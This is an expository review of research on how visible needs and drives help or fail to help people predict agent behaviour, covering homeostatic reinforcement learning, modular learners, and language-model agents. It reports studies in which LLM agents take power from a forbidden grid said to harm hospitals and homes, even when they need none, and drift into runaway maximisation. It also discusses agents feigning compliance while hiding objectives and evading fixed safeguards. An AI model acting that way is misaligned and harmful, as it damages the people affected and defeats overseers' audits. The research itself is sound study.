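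Explanations of an agent's next action may also do little to help people identify its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to work out which of four goals, such as surviving or eating dots, a learned agent was pursuing. With the two kinds of explanation that focused on the next action, people identified the right goal only 28.7 and 22.5 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

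People predict better when an explanation describes the future directly. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how several cooperating agents divide up their tasks. For questions about what could happen next, participants were told which tasks could occur next and which of those were certain. They answered more prediction questions correctly than with a baseline explanation that covered only each agent's own behaviour. But here a program does much of the forecasting and the person reads the result, whereas someone looking at a display of current drives has to do that forecasting themselves.

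### How well people add up rising and falling needs

To forecast a switch between drives, a person has to work out how deficits will change. A hunger deficit, for example, grows over time and shrinks with meals. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, found that people often get problems about quantities that rise and fall in this way wrong, even when they have all the numbers they need.

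In one study, 173 graduate students saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96 per cent) and when the most left (95 per cent). Only 44 per cent could say when the most people were inside, and only 31 per cent when the fewest were. The store is fullest at minute 13, when the two curves cross, because until then more people enter than leave. But 29 per cent chose minute 8, when the number inside was rising fastest.

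Simpler graphs, tables and plain text didn't solve the problem, and neither did replacing the store with a bathtub. When Cronin and colleagues told some students they could leave early if they got everything right, only 16 per cent worked out when the store was fullest on their first attempt. In the last experiment, 282 students drew how the number of people in the store would change. With constant flows, 83 per cent drew the right shape, but with an S-shaped inflow only 19 per cent did. In 71 per cent of the wrong drawings, the number of people followed the shape of the inflow or of the difference between inflow and outflow.

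People might make the same mistake about hunger. Suppose an agent has a hunger deficit of 40, which rises by 1 per step, and it takes one bite per step, removing 6, 5, 4, 3 and then 2. Its hunger falls to 35, 31, 28, 26 and 25. Someone who assumes that hunger follows the size of the bites would expect it to be lowest after the first bite, which is the biggest, but it keeps falling until the last.

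The finding only partly transfers to drives. The students had to work out the level from the flows, whereas an inspector can read the present deficit on a gauge, so the mistake matters only for forecasts. Many drives also rise at a constant rate, which was the easiest case for the students. But a deficit falls while the agent eats and rises again when it stops, and a forecaster has to follow at least two deficits closely enough to work out when one will become more urgent than the other, which can't be done from a drawing of roughly the right shape.

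The wording of the task also matters. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports that about 80 per cent of 277 people of various ages and backgrounds solved purely verbal versions of these problems. Small changes, such as stating the starting level, reduced errors considerably. This suggests that a display might help by giving a written forecast such as "at this rate, thirst will overtake hunger in seven steps", though these experiments didn't involve agents.

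### Predictions several actions ahead

None of these experiments tested whether people can predict a long series of actions. In the war game, participants could see the map before every decision, and each apartment was a separate case, so a wrong guess did not affect the next one. To forecast ten actions of a drive-based agent, a person has to work out what state each action leaves the agent in, then predict the next action from that state. If a person gets nine out of ten single actions right, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. At 69 per cent accuracy, it is about 2 per cent. For the three-reserve agent, even a perfect calculation stops giving correct predictions after about ten switches if the first reading is off by a thousandth.

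There is therefore good evidence that visible drives help people explain what an agent is doing. Whether they help people predict its next action depends on how much there is to calculate and whether people know the rule, and the direct evidence on this comes from other kinds of system. There is no evidence that seeing the drives improves long-range prediction.

R5 would be a good subject for the missing experiment. Researchers could add its sleep priority to the display, stop the video at several points and ask viewers which drive will take control next, which three will follow and when the robot will next fall asleep. They could test the same people with and without the display, much as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two phases to test whether a language model's explanations help people predict it. They could also ask what R5 would have done if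 a wall had not been there. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls this kind of test counterfactual simulation, in which people see what a system did in one case and predict what it would do in an altered one. A viewer who knows only that R5 tends to stop near walls might predict its next nap correctly, but would need to know the release condition to say that R5 would have stayed awake without the wall.

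## What do visible drives reveal when the policy is learned?

R5's designers wrote the rules for when each drive takes control, so a viewer who learns those rules can work out when the robot might fall asleep. Designers of learning agents often write only the drives and a reward, and the agent learns a policy by trial and error. The policy maps the agent's situation and internal state to its actions. An inspector can still read every drive, but the policy may consist of a million numbers set by training rather than by the designers.

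### A reward made of deficits

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can over time, and the designer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from the agent's needs instead. They combine all the deficits *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on into one number, the total drive *D*:

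*D* = (*d*₁ⁿ + *d*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The designer chooses the constants *n* and *m*. *D* is zero when every variable is on target, and it grows as any of them moves away in either direction. The reward for a step is the amount by which *D* falls, which Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write as

reward = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

where β is a scaling constant. If *D* rises, the reward is negative.

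Suppose *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and β is 1, so that *D* is the square root of hunger⁴ + thirst⁴. The same meal, which supplies one unit of food and no water, then earns very different rewards:

| Hunger | Thirst | *D* before the meal | *D* after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.63 | 18.36 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 8 | 65.97 | 64.63 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

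A hungrier agent gets more from the meal, and a thirstier one gets less. In the last row, the agent is already on target, so the meal takes it one unit past the target. With hunger at 4 and thirst at 8, one unit of water would earn 14.42, more than ten times as much as the meal. Keramati and Gutkin chose the form of *D* partly for this effect, because strong needs also suppress unrelated ones in animals. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

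A learning agent adds up its future rewards but gives less weight to later ones. It multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With β at 1, the discounted sum of all rewards works out as

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change *D*₀, its total drive at the start, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later values of *D* as low as possible. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking reward is equivalent to staying near the targets, but only if the discount factor γ is less than 1. Without discounting, an agent whose *D* goes from 16 to 9 to 4 earns 7 + 5 = 12, and one whose *D* goes from 16 to 100 to 4 also earns −84 + 96 = 12. With γ at 0.9, the first earns 11.5 and the second 2.4. An inspector who knows the reward formula but not the discount factor can't rule out that the agent will nearly starve itself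 on the way to its target.

### From the reward to the behaviour

To predict the agent's next action, an inspector needs a map of the environment as well as the drives and the discount factor. Suppose the agent with hunger at 4 and thirst at 8 can either eat now or walk to water, but not both. If γ is 0.5, a drink three steps away is worth 14.42 × 0.5³ = 1.80, which is more than the meal's 1.34. A drink four steps away is worth 0.90, so the agent should eat. If γ is 0.9, it should choose the water when the walk is at most 22 steps. These calculations ignore the growth of both deficits on the way.

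*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that the agent also usually has no model of its body, its surroundings or where the resources are. It has to infer these from experience, and they "implicitly shape the policy". Two agents with the same drives and the same reward can therefore behave differently because they learned in different environments.

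Learning also lets an agent act on a need it doesn't have yet. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared, because the animals learned to warm up at the signal. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the target overall. An inspector watching its temperature would have seen it start to heat itself when it had no deficit. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) says of such behaviour in animals that observing the internal state isn't enough. One also has to know the environment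 and what the animal has learned to predict.

A learned policy can even make a deficit worse for a later benefit. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the body moves away from its target temperature to fight an infection and so gets back to normal sooner. The winner-take-all agents in the earlier examples would never do this, because they compare only their present urgencies.

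However, the reward formula can be enough to predict a learned policy if the best policy is easy to work out. Yoshida and Man simulated two agents, only one of which, the possessor, had access to food. At each step it could eat the food or pass it to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at every step. Eating always kept the possessor's energy high, whereas passing left it exposed to that risk. Yoshida and Man concluded from the rules alone that a possessor rewarded only for its own energy should always eat. In the simulations, it hardly ever passed food, whether or not it could see its partner's energy.

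The researchers then added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's. Low energy raises an agent's drive by about 2.94, so feeding a partner with low energy now earned the possessor a reward of 1.47, while the risk to its own energy subtracted about 0.29 on average. The possessor began to pass food often. If it could also see its partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. An inspector could have predicted most of this by hand from the drive formula, without examining the neural network that made the choices.

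Some learned policies can be read directly. In another of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the agent had one internal variable, which each action raised or lowered by one unit. It stored a learned value for each action at each level, so its policy was a table. One agent started 30 units from its target and was never more than 40 away in a million choices. Among 100,000 such agents that made 1,500 choices each, the furthest any got from the target was 61 units. At levels an agent has never visited, both values in its table are still zero, so the inspector can see that it has learned nothing there and would choose at random. A neural network is harder to inspect because it produces a value for every situation, including those it has never encountered, and its output doesn't show which ones those are.

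### One learner or one for each need

Adding all the deficits into *D* gives the agent a single reward, but the designer can also keep the needs separate. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different place. The agent had a store for each resource, with a target of 5. Each store began at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent could see its stores and the nine squares around it, and it had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

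The first design used a single neural network that learned from the reduction in total drive. The second used four smaller networks, each trained with a reward for only one need. Each design had about 1.09 million parameters in total. Every network estimated how much future reward each of the four possible moves would bring. In the second design, the agent added the four networks' estimates for each move and took the move with the highest total.

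Suppose the food network gives 5 to a step north and 3 to a step east, the water network gives 1 and 4, and the other two networks give both moves zero. East has the higher total, 7 to 6, although the food network scores north higher. As in the free-flow hierarchy, drives pass preferences to the actions, but here the agent has learned those preferences.

The single learner needed a long period of random moves at the start, and it did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The agent with four networks did as well or better with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others, since a trip to the food gives the water network experience of a new part of the grid. The agent with four networks also reached stable levels sooner. Dulberg and colleagues had tuned the discount factor to suit the single learner,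 so the comparison was probably fair to it.

Halfway through some runs, the experimenters fixed the fourth store at 20, a level that neither agent had experienced. The single learner then lost control of its other three stores and didn't clearly recover, while the agent with four networks kept them near their targets. Both agents displayed the same four gauges, but a prediction that the other three stores would carry on as before would have been right only for the agent with four networks.

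The reward formula probably explains much of the difference. Dulberg and colleagues used the same constants as the table above, so a store stuck 15 units from its target adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum inside *D*. If the agent then reduces another deficit from 1 to 0, *D* falls from the square root of 50,626 to 225, a reward of about 0.002. With the other stores on target, the same action would have earned 1. The stuck store makes this reward about 450 times smaller for the single learner, and it shrinks the rewards for correcting smaller deficits even more. It doesn't affect the separate rewards. The unfamiliar reading may also have confused the single network, but the four small networks received it too. An inspector could have found this weakness before the test by putting 20 into the formula.

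*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same group, extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Agents with a separate learner for each need again explored without outside help and coped better with changing surroundings. They also coped better as the number of conflicting needs grew.

Neither study tested which agent is easier to predict, but the separate learners let an inspector see more. The inspector can see that the food network rates north highest even when the agent goes east, and that a lead of 7 to 6 is narrow enough that a small change could reverse the choice. The single network shows only the totals. The separate learners' exploration is also easier to follow, because it comes from disagreement among values the inspector can read rather than from a random-number generator. But the inspector still has to run the networks to get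 those values. Each network receives all four stores as input, so even the food network's estimates may depend on thirst in ways that nobody can work out by hand. The separate learners therefore help much more with explaining a choice and seeing how close it was than with forecasting a choice twenty steps ahead.

### An agent that reads its own needs badly

Dulberg's agents knew their own stores exactly, unlike a robot with a poor battery gauge. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must choose which of its internal gauges to improve. The agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two food squares and two water squares. Its food and water stores ran from 5 down to 0 and lost one unit per step, and it died if either was empty. A third need, air, ran down on the water squares and recovered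 elsewhere, but running out wasn't fatal. A fourth gauge measured nothing and served as a control. An episode ended after 60 steps or at death.

Each gauge showed the true level with some probability and otherwise a wrong level at random. The four probabilities could add up to at most 2.6. One agent spread this sensing budget evenly, so every gauge was right 65 per cent of the time. The other made the gauge for the need it believed most urgent right 90 per cent of the time, which left about 57 per cent for each of the rest. For instance, if it believed its food was at 3 and its water at 1, it would make the water gauge more accurate.

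Across 11 layouts, the agent that sharpened the most urgent gauge survived 41.4 per cent of episodes, against 19.9 per cent for the agent with an even spread. An agent that sharpened the least urgent gauge did worse than either, so unevenness alone didn't help. The doubling depends on the choice of layouts, since no agent survived in the hardest ones and the even-spread agent never survived in the medium ones. On the five easy layouts, the difference between the first two agents was 29 percentage points.

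When food and water took turns as the main problem, choosing which gauge to sharpen at each step raised survival by 23.5 points. On easy layouts where hunger was usually the main problem, an agent that always sharpened the hunger gauge did just as well as one that chose at each step.

Both agents did worse when Grimbly and colleagues raised the budget well above 2.6, even though this gave them better gauges. At a budget of 4, the agent with an even spread read every gauge perfectly but survived less often than when a third of its readings were wrong. They attribute this to overcommitment. The agent plans three steps ahead and chooses a plan at random, with better-looking plans more likely to be chosen, and sharper readings make it favour one plan too strongly. They add that the budget became too large to direct for the agent that sharpened one gauge. That agent set its chosen gauge to 90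 per cent and divided the rest, so at a budget of 4 the other three reached 100 per cent and the most urgent need had the worst gauge.

The second explanation follows from the arithmetic. The first is plausible, but the paper reports no separate test of it. Overcommitment depends on how strongly the agent favours the best-looking plan, and the paper gives two different values for this, 16 in the main text and 1 in the supplement. The budget comparison used only three layouts and eight runs for each setting, and an older version of the agent with an even spread.

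An inspector also has to consider this agent's beliefs, which come between its drives and its behaviour. Its true water level may be 1 while its gauge shows 4 and its belief lies somewhere in between, and it acts on the belief. The inspector can read these beliefs too, because the program stores them. But the agent also learns what its gauges mean, so the same reading can lead to a different belief in its fiftieth episode than in its first. The gauge settings also affect its plans. When Grimbly and colleagues let the sharper readings update the agent's beliefs but left them out of its planning, about half of the benefit disappeared.

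### Language models that read about their needs

In some recent agents, a language model chooses the actions and receives the agent's needs as text. In *Humanoid Agents*, Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023) gave simulated characters basic needs such as hunger, health and energy, along with emotions and degrees of closeness to one another. The characters adapt their daily activities and conversations to these values, and a dashboard shows how the values change over time. The drives are fully visible, but no formula converts a hunger of 7 into an urgency. Instead, the effect of hunger depends on how the model responds to a description of it.

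*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) measured how much that response can vary. In the simulation, four agents running the same language model try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent loses one unit of power per turn and shuts down if it runs out. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 units from a forbidden grid. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it harms humans directly. The agents can also talk, meet and give each other power.

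An agent needs 12.5 units to survive. In the low-power condition, each of the four agents starts with 10 and the battery holds another 10, so all of them survive if each draws 2.5. In the other two conditions they start with 15 or 30 units and need nothing more. An inspector who looked only at the power gauges would expect no tapping when power is plentiful.

For some models this forecast would have been badly wrong. With 30 units per agent, the four copies of Qwen-2.5-72B tapped the grid an average of 19.7 times per run, and 31.3 times in the low-power condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B hardly ever tapped it in any condition. Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, and behaviour differed significantly in about 84 per cent of comparisons between two models under the same conditions. The gauges, rules and prompt were the same each time, so an inspector also had to know which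 model was controlling the agents.

A model with 30 units might take more for at least two reasons. The prompt gives the agents the goal of surviving "by maintaining your personal power", and a model might treat this as an instruction to gather as much power as possible. In that case the need is on the list of drives, but the model interprets it differently from the designer. Or training might have given the model a general tendency to accumulate resources, in which case its behaviour depends on an objective that isn't on the list. Both would produce the same taps, so the power gauge can't be used to tell them apart. One could test between them by rewording the goal as "finish with at least one unit" and seeing whether the tapping stops.

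### Guilt as a variable

Mohammadi and Yavari then added two hormone-like variables to two of the worst-behaved models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. "Cortisol" stands for guilt. It jumps to its maximum of 10 when the agent taps the grid, then falls by 1 per turn. "Endorphin" stands for satisfaction. It rises by 8 when the agent gives or receives power, and by 5 when the agent is at the table where agents can meet. When either variable is above a threshold, the program adds a sentence to what the model reads. The cortisol sentence describes a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to put the mistake right.

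An inspector can calculate when the guilt sentence will appear and disappear. It lasts for about three turns after a tap. Only experiments could show how the model responds to it. In the low-power condition, Gemini tapped the grid on 69 per cent of its turns without the variables and 15 per cent with them. Qwen's figure fell from 60 to 13 per cent. Some agents apologised after a tap, invited others to talk or gave power away, although nobody had told them to.

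The improvement might come from the changing variables or merely from the mention of guilt. To find out, Mohammadi and Yavari also ran a version without any variables, in which the prompt told the models from the start that they would feel guilty after a tap and satisfied after sharing. Yet another version had the variables and also stored a memory of each tap and the guilt that followed. These are the average numbers of taps by all four agents over ten runs:

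| Power | Model | Guilt in the prompt only | Variables | Variables and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gemini | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| High | Qwen | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium | Gemini | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Low | Gemini | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Low | Qwen | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the prompt alone is far less effective, and they cite Qwen's results with low power. The difference is very large in that row, but in the other five the fixed prompt did about as well as the variables without memory, or better. For Gemini at least, most of the benefit seems to come from the words about guilt, whether or not a variable controls when they appear.

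With low power, the visible variables made Qwen's total number of taps much easier to forecast but left Gemini's about as uncertain as before. The standard deviation of Qwen's taps across runs was 6.5 with the fixed prompt, 1.9 with the variables and 0.3 with the variables and memory. The last figure, together with a mean of 3.9, implies that nine runs had exactly four taps and one had three, which would fit each agent tapping about once and then stopping. Gemini's standard deviation was between 1.1 and 1.4 in all three versions.

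### Targets that slip over a long run

A run of 13 turns may be too short to show whether a model keeps to a stated target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten trials of 100 steps each. The tasks were simple and numerical, with nothing to navigate and nobody to negotiate with. The models had to keep one or more variables near their targets, harvest a renewable resource, or balance several goals with diminishing returns. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta), a post about the same work, says the aim was to find out whether language models share a known problem of reinforcement-learning agents, the tendency to maximise one quantity without limit.

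Both models largely succeeded with a single target. With several targets, they often did well for many steps, with actions that clearly fit the task, but then began to increase one variable far beyond its target and neglect the rest. They usually didn't recover. With the renewable resource, one model let it grow to its maximum and then harvested too little, often repeating a needless pattern. The other harvested so much that the resource couldn't grow back properly, though it never ran out.

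This is a form of lock-in, but it arises differently than in the agents with latches or attractors. In those agents, an inspector could point to the threshold or the hump in the landscape that kept one drive in control. Here the targets hadn't changed, and the model kept increasing a variable that was already above its target, so every reading was a reason to stop. Keramati and Gutkin's reward would have been negative for each further increase during training. A target in a prompt has no such effect because it is only an instruction, and whether the model keeps following it depends on training that had nothing to do with these variables.

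An inspector who relied on the deficits would keep predicting a correction that never came. The model's recent actions might be a better predictor, as with the hungry and thirsty mice, whose last choice predicted the next one better than their needs did. A language model reads its own earlier actions as part of its input, so a series of identical choices could make another one more likely. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect something like this in the repeating patterns, which they call "self-imitation drift". If they are right, the inspector should treat the history of the run as one more internal variable. That history is fully visible, but nobody has a formula for its effect.

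Ten trials with two small models can't show how common the problem is, and developers have released far more capable models since both these trials and Mohammadi and Yavari's experiments. A current model might hold several targets for all 100 steps. An inspector would have to run it to find out, because a model that is about to drift can have the same targets and readings as one that isn't.

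## Which designs make behaviour more predictable, and what do they cost?

When a language model's needs are written in its prompt, they are visible, but no formula connects them to what the model does. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes a chatbot design that supplies such formulas. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can.) The program stores the needs as numbers, converts them into urgencies and scores the possible actions before it produces any text. An outer layer, taken from Lian and Goertzel's MetaMo framework, limits how fast the numbers can change. MetaMo also includes a stability condition meant to limit how far apart two runs of the same agent can drift.

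### A chatbot with explicit needs

MetaMo divides an agent's motivational state into goals and modulators. Modulators are settings such as arousal, which affect how the agent thinks rather than what it pursues. In each update, the agent appraises what the situation means for it, then decides what to do. Two higher goals influence this update. Individuation favours stability and staying within safety limits, while transcendence favours exploration and change.

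Mikeda and Goertzel fill in this outline for conversation. Instead of hunger and thirst, their agent has needs for competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Each need has a target range, so the agent isn't supposed to nurture a user without limit. The urgency of a need is

urgency = importance × φ(target − current level)

where φ can be an S-shaped curve, so that small deficits hardly count and large ones count heavily. (Mikeda and Goertzel call the current value a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is a level.) The agent then calculates six modulators:

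| Modulator | What it affects | What the agent calculates it from |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Positive or negative tone of its thinking | Balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
| Arousal | Speed and readiness to act | Sum of the urgencies |
| Dominance | Approach or avoidance | Expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | Detail or speed | How far the strength of the needs exceeds the time pressure |
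| Focus | How firmly it keeps to its current goals | Strength and urgency of the leading goal |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user or to its own thoughts | Ratio of needs it can meet outside to those it can meet inside |

With these settings in place, the agent interprets the user's message and lists possible actions, such as empathising, asking for clarification or staying silent. For each goal, an action has considerations in its favour (*C*) and discouragements against it (*D*), all between 0 and 1. Its score is

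score = sum over all goals of: weight × geometric mean of the *C*s × product of the (1 − *D*)s

The geometric mean keeps a high score on one consideration from hiding a failure on another. Scores of 1 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0. Mikeda and Goertzel want a strong discouragement to work almost like a veto, especially where legitimacy or safety is at stake.

As written, though, a discouragement cancels only the part of the score that belongs to its own goal. Suppose nurturing has a weight of 0.6 and legitimacy 0.4. The agent could give a distressed user medical advice that it isn't qualified to give. If the advice scores 0.9 on nurturing and has a discouragement of 1 under legitimacy, its total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.54. A safer reply that scores 0.5 on both goals totals 0.50, so the agent gives the advice. Entering the same objection under every goal would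 reduce the advice's score to zero. An inspector can find this fault by doing the arithmetic by hand, before anyone talks to the chatbot.

The agent also has a fast way of choosing, which serves the most pressing need, and a slow one, which weighs all the goals. It blends their preferences:

preference = λ × fast + (1 − λ) × slow

The weight λ rises with urgency and arousal, and falls when the situation calls for careful thought. After the action, a governor blends the agent's old state *x* with the new state *x*\* that the rest of the program has calculated:

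next state = (1 − α) × *x* + α × *x*\*

Individuation makes α smaller and transcendence makes it larger. With α at 0.1, the state moves a tenth of the way towards its target at each step.

### What inspection is supposed to buy

Mikeda and Goertzel want motivation to exist as variables that control the agent, not just as text the agent can produce about itself. Someone asking why the chatbot said something should be able to trace the remark to a particular state and choice of action. The log would show, for example, that the chatbot chose to empathise and then clarify, along with the scores of the alternatives.

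They describe their work as an architectural synthesis rather than a complete implemented system. They haven't settled the list of modulators, and they say more about what the agent should do to generate possible actions than about how it should do it. They also haven't finished the mathematical link between the scoring rule and MetaMo's stability guarantee, so nobody has shown that this chatbot would meet the condition. Some code for MetaMo itself is public. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* announces it and invites contributions, but reports no experiments.

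They worry most that a system could learn to feign compliance while pursuing a hidden objective. They respond that its states, actions, confidence levels and limits should stay open to audit. An audit would catch an agent whose actions don't follow from its scores, but it would have more trouble with an agent whose scores are wrong. In this design a language model can help suggest actions, and a useful action that it never suggests never gets a score. If a learned component also estimates the needs, it could classify a distressed user as calm, and the log would then show a low need for nurturing and a choice that looks reasonable.

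A fixed governor may also fail if the agent can modify itself. Goertzel (2024) argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that a system with both unchangeable and adaptable parts will often find ways around the unchangeable ones.

### What the stability condition guarantees

MetaMo's condition compares any two states *x* and *y* of the same agent. If *F* is one full update and *d* is the distance between two states, then

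*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*) + ε, with *c* < 1

With ε at zero, this is contraction: every update brings the two states closer together. A positive ε allows some slack. To see what the condition implies in the long run, start with two runs a distance *d*₀ apart and apply it repeatedly:

1. After one step, the gap is at most *c* *d*₀ + ε.
2. After two steps, it is at most *c*² *d*₀ + *c*ε + ε.
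3. After *n* steps, it is at most *c*ⁿ *d*₀ + ε(1 + *c* + *c*² + … + *c*ⁿ⁻¹).
4. As *n* grows, the first term vanishes and the sum approaches 1/(1 − *c*), so the bound approaches ε/(1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.5. If the agent's variables run from 0 to 1, one run could have a need at 0.3 and the other at 0.8, so the bound helps very little in predicting what either will do. The guarantee also allows runs that start close together to separate quickly. If two runs start 0.001 apart, it allows a gap of 0.051 after one step and 0.26 after seven.

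The condition even permits chaos on a small scale. If a variable stays within a band 0.09 wide but otherwise moves like a waiting reserve of the chaotic three-drive agent, small differences in it double at each step until they fill the band. The variable still satisfies the condition with *c* = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Mikeda and Goertzel write that, in practice, the condition prevents small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour within a few cycles. This is true only if ε/(1 − *c*) is small compared with the margins by which one action usually beats another.

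If ε were zero, the contraction mapping principle, which Goertzel states, would apply. It guarantees exactly one state that the update leaves unchanged, and every run approaches that state, so an inspector wouldn't need to read the starting state to predict where the agent ends up. But an agent that has to eat and drink in turn can't settle into one state, so it needs some slack. Suppose two runs of such an agent are half a cycle apart, so that they always differ by 0.5. The condition then requires 0.5 ≤ 0.9 × 0.5 + ε, so ε must be at least 0.05.

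A chatbot is in a slightly better position, because new messages keep changing its update rule. If two copies start in different states but receive the same messages, contraction makes them converge on the same changing state. This holds only while they keep receiving the same messages, and the messages they receive depend on what they say.

### Why a governor doesn't guarantee contraction

The governor makes every change gradual, which looks like a way to meet the condition. Whether it does depends on the rule that calculates the target. Suppose this rule turns a gap of *d* between two runs into a gap of at most *kd* + *J*. Here *k* is the factor by which it stretches differences, and *J* is the largest jump it can make when the runs fall on opposite sides of a tie. With the same α in both runs, the gap after blending is at most

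(1 − α)*d* + α(*kd* + *J*) = [1 − α(1 − *k*)]*d* + α*J*

If the target rule doubles differences, then *k* is 2, and with α at 0.1 the factor in square brackets is 1.1. The gap can then grow by 10 per cent per step, so the agent is not contracting. Doubling is a plausible assumption, since an S-shaped urgency curve with a slope of 2.5 in the middle turns deficits of 0.50 and 0.51, which are 0.01 apart, into urgencies 0.025 apart.

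Blending still makes a small gap take longer to grow. A gap of 0.001 takes 66 steps to reach 0.5 if it grows by 10 per cent per step, but only 9 if it doubles each step.

If *k* is below 1, the agent meets the condition with *c* = 1 − α(1 − *k*) and ε = α*J*. But the long-run bound is then *J*/(1 − *k*), which does not depend on α, so a slower governor only makes the runs take longer to separate. For example, suppose the target depends only on which of two actions the agent chose, and the two targets are 0.5 apart, so *k* = 0 and *J* = 0.5. An α of 0.1 gives *c* = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the figures used above, and a bound of 0.5. Halving α changes *c* to 0.95 and ε to 0.025, but the bound is still 0.5.

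The governor makes the agent respond more slowly. With α at 0.1, the agent needs seven steps to get halfway to a new target and 22 to get nine-tenths of the way. If the governor applies to the agent's needs, the agent might take several turns to fully account for an emergency that a user suddenly mentions. The agent could raise α in an emergency, but α would then depend on its state, so two runs could also diverge because they moved at different speeds.

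### Close states, opposite actions

Suppose the chatbot's fast path gives 0.7 to empathising and 0.3 to a breathing exercise, while its slow path gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the chatbot takes the action with the higher total, the two actions tie when λ is 0.6. Suppose λ is the logistic function of urgency plus arousal minus the need for careful thought. When these are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.90, λ is 0.599 and the chatbot suggests the exercise. Raising urgency to 0.81 makes λ 0.601, and the chatbot empathises instead. The user may log off after being given the exercise but talk for another ten minutes after receiving sympathy. The two runs then receive different messages, so a bound that assumes the same input no longer applies.

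Collins described such jumps in hybrid systems generally, and *Topological dynamics of generic piecewise continuous contractive maps in n dimensions* (2010) describes them in rules that contract within each region. ε must be at least as large as the largest jump at any tie, however strongly the agent contracts elsewhere.

Jumps can produce chaos even when each rule contracts distances. Kruglikov and Rypdal, in *A piece-wise affine contracting map with positive entropy*, construct an example on a diamond divided by a horizontal line between its left corner, A, and its right corner, B. A state above the line moves to a point near A, and a state below it moves to a point near B. Each update also brings the state closer to a corner. In one version, it multiplies the distance to the corner by 0.4 and a small difference in height by 0.8. Both shrink, but the difference in height doubles relative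 to the distance.

Because the dividing line runs through both corners, the state gets closer and closer to a tie, and finer and finer details decide which corner comes next. The number of distinguishable runs doubles with each step, as it does for the chaotic three-drive agent. An inspector can predict that the state will be very near A or B, but can't predict which one far ahead.

Such cases are exceptional. *Piecewise Contractions* (Jain and Liverani, 2024) studies rules that bring states closer together within each region but may jump at the borders. It shows that if the long-run states stay away from every border, the agent settles into repeating cycles. For smooth rules that never merge two states within a region, an arbitrarily small change to the rule is enough to keep the long-run states away from the borders, and they stay away under further small changes.

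They also give an equivalent condition that a designer could try to check. For some number *N*, any two starting states that lead to the same first *N* choices must also lead to the same later choices. After watching *N* choices, an inspector could then predict the order of service indefinitely. The agent that always clears its largest need completely is predictable in this way, but its other needs have to wait while it does so. The theorem doesn't guarantee that *N* will be small, and it assumes a fixed rule, whereas a user can send the chatbot something new at any moment.

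### Emotions that build up and settle

Mikeda and Goertzel build on a family of models that has been studied in simulation. *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2012) formalises part of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of perception, knowledge and motivation, and borrows ideas from MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's implementation of that theory. In the paper's simulations, the agents' emotions arose from their interaction with their environment.

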